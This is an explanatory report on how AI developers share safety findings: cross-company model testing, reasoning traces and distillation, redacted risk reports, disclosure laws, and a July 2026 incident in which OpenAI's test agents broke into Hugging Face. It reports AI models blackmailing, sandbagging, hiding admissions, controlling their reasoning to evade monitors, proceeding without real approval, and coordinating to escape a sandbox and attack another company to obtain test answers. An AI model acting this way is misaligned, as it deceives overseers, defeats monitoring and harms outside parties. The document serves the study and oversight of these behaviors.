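| Anthropic | Blackmail in a staged scenario | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web search | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more things up |
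| OpenAI | Disguised forbidden questions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than Claude, but grading errors explained most of the gap |
| OpenAI | Temptations to deceive | o3 and Sonnet 4 deceived least; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did poorly |

Anthropic concluded that none of the models was egregiously misaligned. It also found that o3 was often as well aligned as its own best models, or better.

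Both companies warned against using the results to rank models, partly because each had designed its tests around its own models' weaknesses. OpenAI had found some of its test prompts by attacking its own models, then tried them on Claude. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around known problems with Claude and had to modify them before they worked on o3 and o4-mini. A model from another company may do well on such a test because it has different weaknesses.

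### What the companies learned about their own models

The exercise mostly confirmed what OpenAI already believed. Its reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before answering, had done better than its other models in internal safety tests, and they did better in Anthropic's tests too. The problems Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's existing research priorities. OpenAI found the less conventional scenarios, such as whistleblowing, useful because they covered areas it had not prioritized in its own tests.

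Anthropic said OpenAI's results gave it new evidence about Claude's limitations, including how well the model follows instructions and resists attacks. Testing OpenAI's models also showed Anthropic how to improve its own tests.

It is less clear whether either company changed a model as a result. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic and more resistant to misuse, but it released the model in early August, only weeks after the tests. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company attributed these improvements to the other's findings. The evidence that recipients could act on what they learned is therefore weaker here than in the case of the leaked model width, where Google and OpenAI both changed their interfaces.

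### Why a test reveals less than a report

A tester using an API sees what a model does but learns nothing directly about how the developer trained it. When OpenAI explained GPT-4o's sycophancy in its own report, it had to disclose one of its reward signals. Anthropic measured sycophancy in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only by talking to them, so its results contain nothing about rewards, data or the order of training stages.

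OpenAI therefore did not have to give Anthropic a description of its training with the secrets removed, which would have left Anthropic wondering what was missing. Inference leaks were still possible, since outputs can reveal facts such as a model's width, but most of what Anthropic could infer this way was already available to any paying customer.

The tester may reveal more than the company whose model it tests. Every prompt sent through an API reaches the other company's servers, so a developer that runs private safety tests on a rival's model gives the rival those tests. The rival could save them and train its next model to pass. Anthropic risked less because it was already releasing several of its tests to other developers. It expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organizing. It thought publishing tests would reach more developers.

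### Failures without causes

With this method, a tester can find a failure without being able to explain it. OpenAI found that Opus 4 did worse on the deception tasks with reasoning on than with it off. The cause could have been a reward signal, the training data or something about the tasks, but OpenAI had no way to check. Anthropic could look through its own training records, but OpenAI and other developers would learn the cause only if Anthropic told them, and they need to know it to check whether their own training has the same fault.

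A model's outputs sometimes suggest why it behaved as it did. Claude resisted some forbidden questions that OpenAI had translated into rare languages, apparently because it didn't understand them. Anthropic could infer that a version of Claude with better language skills might answer the same questions. But the outputs suggested only the immediate reason for this result, and most results came with no such clue.

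A tester can also cause failures by using an unfamiliar model badly. Anthropic ran most of its tests with software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of conversations. In a separate test of secret sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their software, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI could easily have pointed out such problems, and the companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

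### Reasoning traces as evidence

The companies had unequal access to the reasoning traces of each other's models. Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that required access to a model's "private reasoning text". OpenAI quoted reasoning from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 but did not specify whether this was the full text or a summary. It also published excerpts of reasoning from its own model, o3.

These excerpts show how much a tester can miss without traces. In one test, OpenAI gave Opus 4 a password to protect, and an attacker asked it to repeat all its instructions. In its reasoning, the model identified the request as a trick and concluded that it should return nothing. But when it explained this decision in its answer, it quoted the password. Someone who saw only the answer might have thought the trick had fooled the model. The trace shows that the model recognized the attack, so training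 it to recognize more attacks would probably not help.

Reasoning traces are even more important when a model fails on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI gave o3 a test and made it appear that a high score would lead the model's developers to remove some of its knowledge. Its reasoning trace included a plan to answer several questions incorrectly. From the answers alone, these deliberate errors would look just like ignorance.

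Reasoning traces are more informative for some models than for others. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception. In one case, Opus 4 exploited a loophole to exceed a computing quota, then planned an explanation that would avoid "direct admission" of what it had done.

Whether a trace is good evidence also depends on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both later discovered that they had accidentally let scoring models read some traces during training. A rival with full access to the traces could not have known this, and would have needed some information about training to judge how far to trust them.

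### How distillation uses the same text

Reasoning traces are also some of the best material for distillation. A competitor could use the traces of another company's model (the teacher) to train its own (the student) as follows:

1. It collects a large number of difficult problems, for example in mathematics and programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the traces and answers.
3. It checks the answers and discards the attempts that failed.
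4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, one token at a time.
5. It tests the student on new problems. It can then improve the student further with its own reinforcement learning.

In the fourth step, training adjusts the student to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where *x* is the problem, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens the teacher wrote, and *p* is the probability the student gave to each token after seeing the problem and the tokens before it. *L* is large when the teacher's text surprises the student, and falls as the student learns to write the same way.

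Suppose the answer to a problem is 113. A student model trained only on the answer has to learn by itself how to reach it. If the student is trained on the teacher's 4,000-token trace, it also learns from each step of the solution, including where the teacher found an error and tried another method. The competitor can thus copy problem-solving habits that the first company may have needed a great deal of reinforcement learning to produce.

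The part of a trace that shows how a model decided to cheat also shows how it reasons, so an editor can't remove one without removing the other. An editor can still cut details such as the model's width from a report without affecting the safety content.

### OpenAI's decision to hide o1's traces

OpenAI had to decide who could see this text when it introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It chose to show users a summary written by a model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives several reasons:

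- **Monitoring.** OpenAI wanted to be able to read the traces for signs of bad behavior, such as manipulating the user. For this to work, it could not train the model to make its reasoning comply with company policy or please users.
- **Unsuitable content.** A trace that nobody had trained to follow the rules might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see.
- **User experience.** OpenAI listed this without explaining it.
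- **Competitive advantage.** OpenAI did not explain this either. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took it to mean that OpenAI did not want other companies to train models on reasoning it had paid to develop. He objected to the decision as someone who builds software with these models.

OpenAI acknowledged that hiding the traces had disadvantages.

OpenAI's reasons for hiding raw traces apply much more to the public and to rivals than to outside evaluators. Showing the traces to millions of users would put pressure on OpenAI to make them more presentable, which could ruin them as evidence. A rival's safety team would not create this pressure, but it works for a competitor. An outside evaluator with a duty of confidentiality raises neither problem, provided it keeps the text secure.

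The amount of text shared also matters. OpenAI published several complete traces when it announced o1, to demonstrate the model's abilities. A few traces are of little use for distillation, which needs many, but they can be enough to show other developers what a failure looks like. They don't show how common the failure is, and the company chooses which ones to publish.

### Three ways to share a trace

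| Who sees what | Use for safety | Risk of distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees a summary | Shows the general approach, but may omit the incriminating part | Lower, though summaries and answers still teach something |
| Evaluators see full traces in confidence | Lets a few outsiders search for deception and measure how often it occurs | Low if the evaluator prevents leaks |
| Everyone sees full traces | Lets anyone check the developer's claims | High |

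Summaries lose the exact wording that a tester needs. In a trace from an impossible coding task, o3 used many odd phrases, such as "illusions overshadow", as it considered writing tests that its own program would pass. A summary might describe this only as adapting the tests, which would be accurate, but a reader would not realize that the model had planned to cheat.

Full publication would solve this problem, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, chose it for its R1 model. But it would also give a company's rivals the teaching material described above, and several American companies already exchange information about attempts to distill their models.

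Confidential access is a compromise for outside evaluators, such as Apollo, METR (a non-profit that measures what AI models can do) and the UK's AI Security Institute. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September 2026, reports that Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of the model, with visible traces and high-volume access on two of them. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

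The low rate of misbehavior looks like a great improvement, but the reasoning traces gave Apollo a reason to doubt it. Astra's traces included the possibility that it was in a test in 41.1% of samples at one of the highest reasoning settings, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. A model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a possible test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo would have had much less reason to question the result without the traces.

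Apollo had no access to the traces of GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not compare Astra with that model, which would have been the most useful comparison. It used the older GPT-5.5 instead, which had mentioned being tested in 27.7% of samples at the same setting. In this case, the system card mentions the gap and the reason for it.

UK AISI also used the traces when it placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises and watched for attacks on targets outside the exercise. Astra often asked for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning showed that it knew the replies were automated, so it had not mistaken them for approval.

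A rival's safety team could get some of the same benefit if the developer shared only traces from safety tests. Anthropic could send OpenAI its test prompts, and OpenAI could run them and return the traces. Anthropic would then have to trust OpenAI not to edit or omit any results. A student model would probably learn less from text about falsifying data in an invented laboratory than from solutions to hard mathematics problems. But the risk for OpenAI would grow with the number and difficulty of the tasks, and testing whether a model sabotages difficult research requires giving it difficult research to do.

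### Astra's less informative traces

Astra's reasoning traces are also worse evidence than those of earlier models. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. In some tests, Astra sandbagged or committed sabotage when instructed to, and the model monitoring it did not catch it.

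The system card reports a test of this control, in which OpenAI gave models ordinary exam questions with an instruction about the trace, such as to avoid certain words. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When told not to think about the question at all, Astra filled one trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

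Astra also tends to write shorter reasoning traces, and some are empty. This accounts for most of the decline in how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from them, and the decline mostly disappears when the traces are longer. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a long chain of reasoning inside unrelated text. It also stressed that the evidence of evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that in other tests Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

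The most commercially sensitive question is why this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed safety experts. This design lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

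OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that changes in the model's design did not explain its greater control over its traces. It was also fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalized what the model wrote in them. Greater control was correlated with a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause. Outsiders can't check these statements without knowing the model's design and training process, which are capability secrets.

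Other developers can still act on the warning without knowing anything about Astra's design. The test of control uses public benchmarks and a published method, so a company can run it on its own models and see whether the score is rising.

If traces become less reliable, safety teams will need other evidence, and some of it may be harder to share. For example, OpenAI is investigating how to monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. An ordinary API doesn't provide these, so a rival or evaluator would need deeper access to the model, which could reveal more about its design than the traces do.

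### Talks on a second exercise

OpenAI and Anthropic considered testing each other's models again in 2026, but there appear to be no reports that they completed a second exercise. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to an agreement. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the negotiations as ongoing, but Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* said the deal had lapsed after reaching the contract stage. In November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

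*OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models. These terms would not have covered unreleased models, so a rival could have found a dangerous flaw only after customers had the model.

The companies would also have agreed not to keep data from the tests. This would make distillation harder, since a company can't train a model on outputs it has deleted. If the rule also applied to the prompts each company received, it would protect the tester's private tests. But deleting transcripts makes it harder to investigate a result later, as researchers found after measuring the width of OpenAI's models. A safety team that later learned of a new kind of deception could not search the old conversations for it.

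## Redacted risk reports and the laws that govern redaction

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each company found failures but rarely learned what had caused them. A developer can show an outsider more by writing a full risk report, letting a chosen reviewer read all of it, and publishing a redacted version. Competitors see only the public version, so they depend on the reviewer to tell them whether anything important is missing.

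### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic (2025) tried this arrangement with a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, meaning harmful actions the model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, such as the model hiding a backdoor in Anthropic's code or corrupting its successors' training data. It concluded that the risk was very low, though not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

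Anthropic said it redacted some text from its pilot sabotage risk report because it would have helped people misuse AI, and other text because it was commercially sensitive and disclosing it wouldn't have benefited the public enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as relatively small. They covered Anthropic's training data filtering, its training methods, the differences between model generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred.

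The most important redaction was an estimate of how much *effective compute* had grown between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Effective compute combines the amount of computing used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If the amount of computing grows by a factor *C* and efficiency by a factor *A*, effective compute grows by

$$E = C \times A$$

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's voluntary safety rules, gives an example in which computing and efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows ninefold. A safety reviewer needs to know how much effective compute grew, because a very large jump would weaken the argument that Opus 4 behaves much like its predecessor. But a rival that knew this figure, and had estimated the growth in computing from the number of chips Anthropic was using, could divide the first by the second to find out how much Anthropic's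 training methods had improved.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote only that the differences between the two models were small enough to rule out dramatic differences in ability. But it did reveal a loose limit for the next model, Opus 4.1, by listing conditions under which its conclusions might not apply to a new model. One was at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the previous model, or a pretraining improvement worth at least a fivefold increase in computing. Anthropic then argued that Opus 4.1 met none of the conditions, so a reader can infer that both multiples were below five. This reveals little, because Anthropic released Opus 4.1 less than three months after Opus 4 and nobody would have expected a larger jump.

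### What METR read

METR's official review ran from August 20 to October 28, 2025. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests, and internal evidence about how well Opus 4 could act autonomously. METR also had permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. For example, it asked whether the reasoning traces it had seen were complete, whether any training had quietly reduced a dangerous ability, and whether the model had ever been penalized for writing about deception in its reasoning. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

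Anthropic also asked METR to assess the redactions themselves, on four points:

1. What kind of information Anthropic had redacted, and how much.
2. Whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave the public.
3. Whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency.
4. Whether any redaction was relevant to METR's own disagreements with the report.

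METR thought the redactions were justified on balance. It believed publishing the missing details would do little for safety or transparency, or even do harm, and would plausibly help Anthropic's competitors. The only two redactions that affected its assessment were the effective compute estimate and some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this information, and the final version at least identifies what kind of evidence is missing.

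METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. The main disagreement was that METR thought Opus 4 might act on misaligned motives without writing them down, in which case Anthropic's tests would not reveal them.

### How far a reader can rely on METR

The best reason to trust METR's review is that it led Anthropic to change the report. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the issues that no longer appear.

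METR also uncovered an error in what Anthropic had told it. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report, and the published version acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning.

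METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, although Anthropic explained how it had made them. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

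*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the interview as a response to the worry that developers lie about their safety tests. But one interview is a weak check on a company's honesty, since a single employee knows only part of how the company trains a model. The post also recommends the redaction scheme for publishing risk reports without leaking sensitive information.

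METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information, not approval of its conclusions, and said that Anthropic changed nothing.

METR had both versions of the report, so it could see that Anthropic had marked every redaction and described the missing material accurately. It was much less able to tell whether the redacted figures were correct, so a reader who accepts them is mostly trusting Anthropic.

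There appear to be no reports that the redacted passages leaked, although Anthropic had given its technical employees access to the full text. The company also considered whether Opus 4 itself might deliberately leak Anthropic's proprietary information, and this was the kind of sabotage the company was least able to rule out.

### What a rival's engineers could use

METR's verdict on the redactions and its agreement that the risk was low mostly help people who have to decide whether to trust Anthropic, such as customers and officials. A rival's engineers can't act on either one. The risk finding applies to Anthropic's models, and the rival trains its own differently.

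Engineers could learn more from what Anthropic left in the report. Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, review its staff's coding sessions with Opus 4 for misbehavior. In the first week of internal use, this monitor checked over 95% of about 15,000 sessions, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. In a test with invented attacks, the monitor caught half of them at a setting that raised false alarms on about 0.1% of ordinary internal traffic. Another developer could run a similar test on its own monitor and compare the results.

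Anthropic also admitted that most of its employees let the coding tool make changes without asking each time, which weakened human review. Any company can check whether its staff do the same, and none of this would help a competitor train a stronger model.

METR's checklist may be even more useful to a rival. METR had used a similar list to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5. It then asked Anthropic the questions, and one of Anthropic's answers led to the discovery about reasoning traces. METR brought a useful question from one company to another without revealing how either had answered it. It also published the questions, so xAI or Xiaomi could ask their own training teams.

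Questions can occasionally leak secrets too. The checklist gives examples of innovations that Anthropic should have mentioned, such as new ways of using more computing when answering and a scratchpad shared between many copies of a model. Nothing suggests that METR had seen these elsewhere. But if a reviewer added a very specific example after visiting one company, the next company could guess where it came from. A reviewer can reduce this risk by finalizing the list in advance and sending every company the same one.

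### Risk Reports under Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic made publishing redacted risk reports a regular practice in 2026. Under the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It may redact text to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy, among other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that the reason will often be very general.

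Anthropic also has to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. An earlier version of the policy gave the full report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information was both important to the risk assessment and very sensitive. Having a smaller group reduces the chance that a departing employee takes a secret to a rival, but fewer people can notice a misleading redaction.

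The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that has dramatically sped up AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors, can ask for a review when the policy doesn't require one, and must approve the reviewers.

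In such a review, the outside reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law or Anthropic's legal rights require. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they answer the same four questions about redactions that METR answered. They cannot publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but are otherwise free to criticize the report and Anthropic's conduct.

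Anthropic has sought reviews without meeting these conditions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR published reviews of two successive versions of that report. It did the same for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, and METR (2026) expected the public text of that section to change too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the Risk Reports a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

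The reports can also contain findings that a rival could act on immediately. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Another developer could check the same day whether its own contractors bypass its filters. The figure, about 400,000 messages a day, also gives competitors an idea of how much contractor work Anthropic was using. Anthropic could have written "a large number" without making the warning less useful to other developers, but the public would have had no idea how serious the lapse was.

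Anthropic also says it will make a significant effort to match a rival's performance if it has strong evidence that the rival's safeguard works significantly better than its own, and if it could adopt that safeguard at similar or lower cost. A redacted report may not provide that evidence, because companies are especially likely to remove the details that show how well a safeguard works and what it costs.

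### Evaluators inside the company

METR has also tried an arrangement with weaker rules about redaction. Several companies gave METR nonpublic information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They could redact or anonymize anything nonpublic about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies could also leave the project without an announcement until they had approved the use of their information. METR considered this better than earlier arrangements in which companies had to approve certain reports, but said it had not designed the project to hold companies firmly to account.

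Readers can see each gap in Anthropic's pilot report and judge how much it might matter, but they can't see most of the gaps in METR's multi-company report. METR says that report lost several interesting details that supported its main claims. A rival's safety team might have found those details more useful than the conclusions.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator who can watch a model's training relies less on what staff write or say about it afterward. Such an evaluator might have noticed the pressure on Opus 4's reasoning traces before Anthropic gave METR the wrong answer.

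But evaluators who see more also have more secrets to protect, so both companies wanted control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported. The companies have reason to fear leaks to competitors because few organizations can do this work. METR, for example, has reviewed models from both companies and also investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

An evaluator who works with both companies might learn that both have the same fault but only one knows about it. A strict duty of confidentiality would prevent the evaluator from warning the other. The contracts could let evaluators pass on a general warning, such as "check whether your scoring models can read reasoning traces", without naming the company or describing its training. This warning would be about as general as the third level of the invented report about a model that edited its tests.

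### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act both make developers disclose safety information, but they differ in their approach to redaction. In Europe, the details come mainly from a code of practice that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused to sign.

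| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public can read | The company's safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk | A summary of the training content, plus shortened versions of the safety framework and risk report where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What the company may remove | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken its safeguards |
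| Whether it must explain | Yes, it must describe the type of redaction and the reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret | The code has no rule that a company must mark each removal |
| Who receives the full text | Nobody automatically, but the company must keep it for five years | The EU's AI Office, with redactions only where national security law requires them |

In California, the public can see that something has been removed and learn roughly why, but no official routinely compares the full text with the public version. In Europe, an official body reads the full risk report, but the public may receive a summary that doesn't show where material was left out. Readers of such a summary are in a similar position to readers of METR's multi-company report.

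California's SB 53 also gives companies more freedom to redact than the arrangement METR used to judge Anthropic's redactions. METR had to weigh the company's interest against the public's, while SB 53 lets a company remove whatever it must to protect a trade secret, no matter how useful the information would be for safety. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A better method for stopping a model from cheating could qualify, particularly if it also made the model a better programmer.

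New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version, from June 2025, would have given the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to a developer's full safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Lawmakers later rewrote the act to follow California's law closely, including its approach to redaction. Lawfare notes that the main duties in both states apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. A smaller company that trails the leaders can therefore read their reports without having to publish equally detailed ones.

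Anthropic supported both state laws and a third transparency bill, Illinois' SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough. He wants qualified third parties to test advanced models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wants a government agency to have the power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. With mandatory testing, the public would depend less on a company's redacted account, but other developers would benefit only if the testers could share their findings with them.

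Neither SB 53 nor the European rules give competitors access to unredacted safety findings. But California requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must produce an annual report from 2027 with anonymized and combined information about them. This report could show developers which kinds of failure are becoming more common. With so few large developers, however, readers may be able to guess which company had an incident, and the office may have to describe incidents so generally that the report is of little use to engineers.

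### When governments pass information on

A company that gives a government its full report also has to consider where the government might send it. Thurnherr examined this problem for the UK and US AI safety institutes, which belong to an international network of similar bodies. The two institutes had better access to leading companies than the other members did, but the companies gave much of that access voluntarily. If the institutes shared proprietary information too widely, companies might tell them less.

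The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each institute has a probability *p* of leaking a document, and leaks are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* institutes leaks it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each institute had a 2% chance of leaking a document (an invented figure), a document held by ten institutes would have about an 18% chance of leaking. A company that can choose what to report may respond by leaving out the most sensitive findings. The institutes in the network could then know less than if the first institute had promised not to share.

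Thurnherr notes that companies can withhold information more easily when an institute has no power to demand it or doesn't know what to ask for. She would keep detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies out of the network, because a leak could show other attackers how to steal a model. She thinks less detailed versions could be shared more widely. Companies can also benefit from sharing between institutes, because if governments agree on how to test models, developers don't have to meet different requirements in each country.

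Thurnherr suggests that a legal duty to report reduces the problem, because institutes that could compel disclosure would have less need to stay on good terms with companies. The EU can require developers to provide documentation. It must protect their trade secrets, but the AI Act lets it exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to adequate confidentiality rules. California's emergency office can send incident reports to the federal government after seriously considering the risk to trade secrets and security.

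Governments have a harder time compelling companies to disclose findings that officials don't know exist. METR asked Anthropic the right question about reasoning traces, and Anthropic's first answer was still wrong. A government that doesn't know which question to ask still depends on companies to volunteer information, so it has to persuade them that it won't share the information too widely.

### Different details for different readers

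Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes deciding who should receive each detail separately. He starts from a 2024 commitment by sixteen AI companies to be open about their safety work, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The companies agreed to share more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Belfield applies this to information about a training run that has not yet begun. Four of his examples show how the answers differ:

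| Information | Use to a government | Danger of publishing it | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Have evaluators ready when the model is finished | Competitors can predict the release date and change their own plans | Depends on whether the public benefit outweighs the commercial cost |
| Expected computing | Estimate the model's abilities, and see whether it will cross a legal threshold | Competitors learn about its cost and likely performance | Depends on the same comparison |
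| Security measures | Judge whether spies could steal the model | Attackers learn where the weak points are | The public learns whether security is good enough; the government gets the details |
| Who will test the model, and for how long | Check that testing is adequate | Very little | Everyone |

Security is the clearest example of tiering. The public gets a conclusion, and a government gets the evidence behind it. This resembles Anthropic's arrangement with METR and has the same limitation for a rival's engineers, who would learn that a company considers its security adequate but not how to improve their own. Belfield suggests that companies could share security practices through a third party or a government process, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of contact between competitors.

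Deciding on each detail separately can fail when details combine. Belfield considers it an advantage that a government can compare the length of a training run, the computing, the size of the dataset and the expected abilities, because inconsistencies would show that something needs explaining. Competitors can make the same comparison. Suppose a company keeps its total computing secret but publishes its training dates and the size of its data center. If the center has 100,000 chips, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training runs for 90 days at 40% of full speed, the total is

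$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. The speed of the chips is usually public, and an engineer can make a reasonable guess about the 40%. The company would therefore have disclosed roughly the number it meant to hide. Whoever decides what each group of readers may see has to consider everything that group already knows.

Belfield's tiers also don't include one for a competitor's safety team, which receives only what the public does. Such a team may need attack prompts that are too dangerous to publish, but it has no use for the training dates that a government needs. A reviewer or government agency that holds the full report could prepare a version for these teams. It would include the test that exposed a fault and the safeguard that failed, but omit the scale of the training run. METR was in a position to do this in 2025,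 but Anthropic had asked it only whether the redactions were reasonable, not whether another developer needed any of the redacted material.

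## The reports on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. Unlike the harm considered in METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, this harm had already happened, and OpenAI owed the victim and the public an explanation that its competitors would also read. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a separate report on the agents' behavior the same day.

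### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task describes a flaw in a program, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to measure everything the models could do.

The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*:

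- **May.** Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service. Late in the month, a team at OpenAI noticed the notes and some forbidden internet use.
- **June 27 to July 7.** Staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the notes, and resumed testing.
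- **July 8 to 13.** Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16.** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- **July 19 to 21.** After another alert, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the attackers, told Hugging Face and then told the public.

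OpenAI probably could not have hidden its role for long. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it had already come across the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation when the two companies compared findings on July 20.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

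### Why the agents did it

At first, the agents seemed to have wanted to steal answers, a natural conclusion for anyone who could see what they had done but not their reasoning. Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched the company's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

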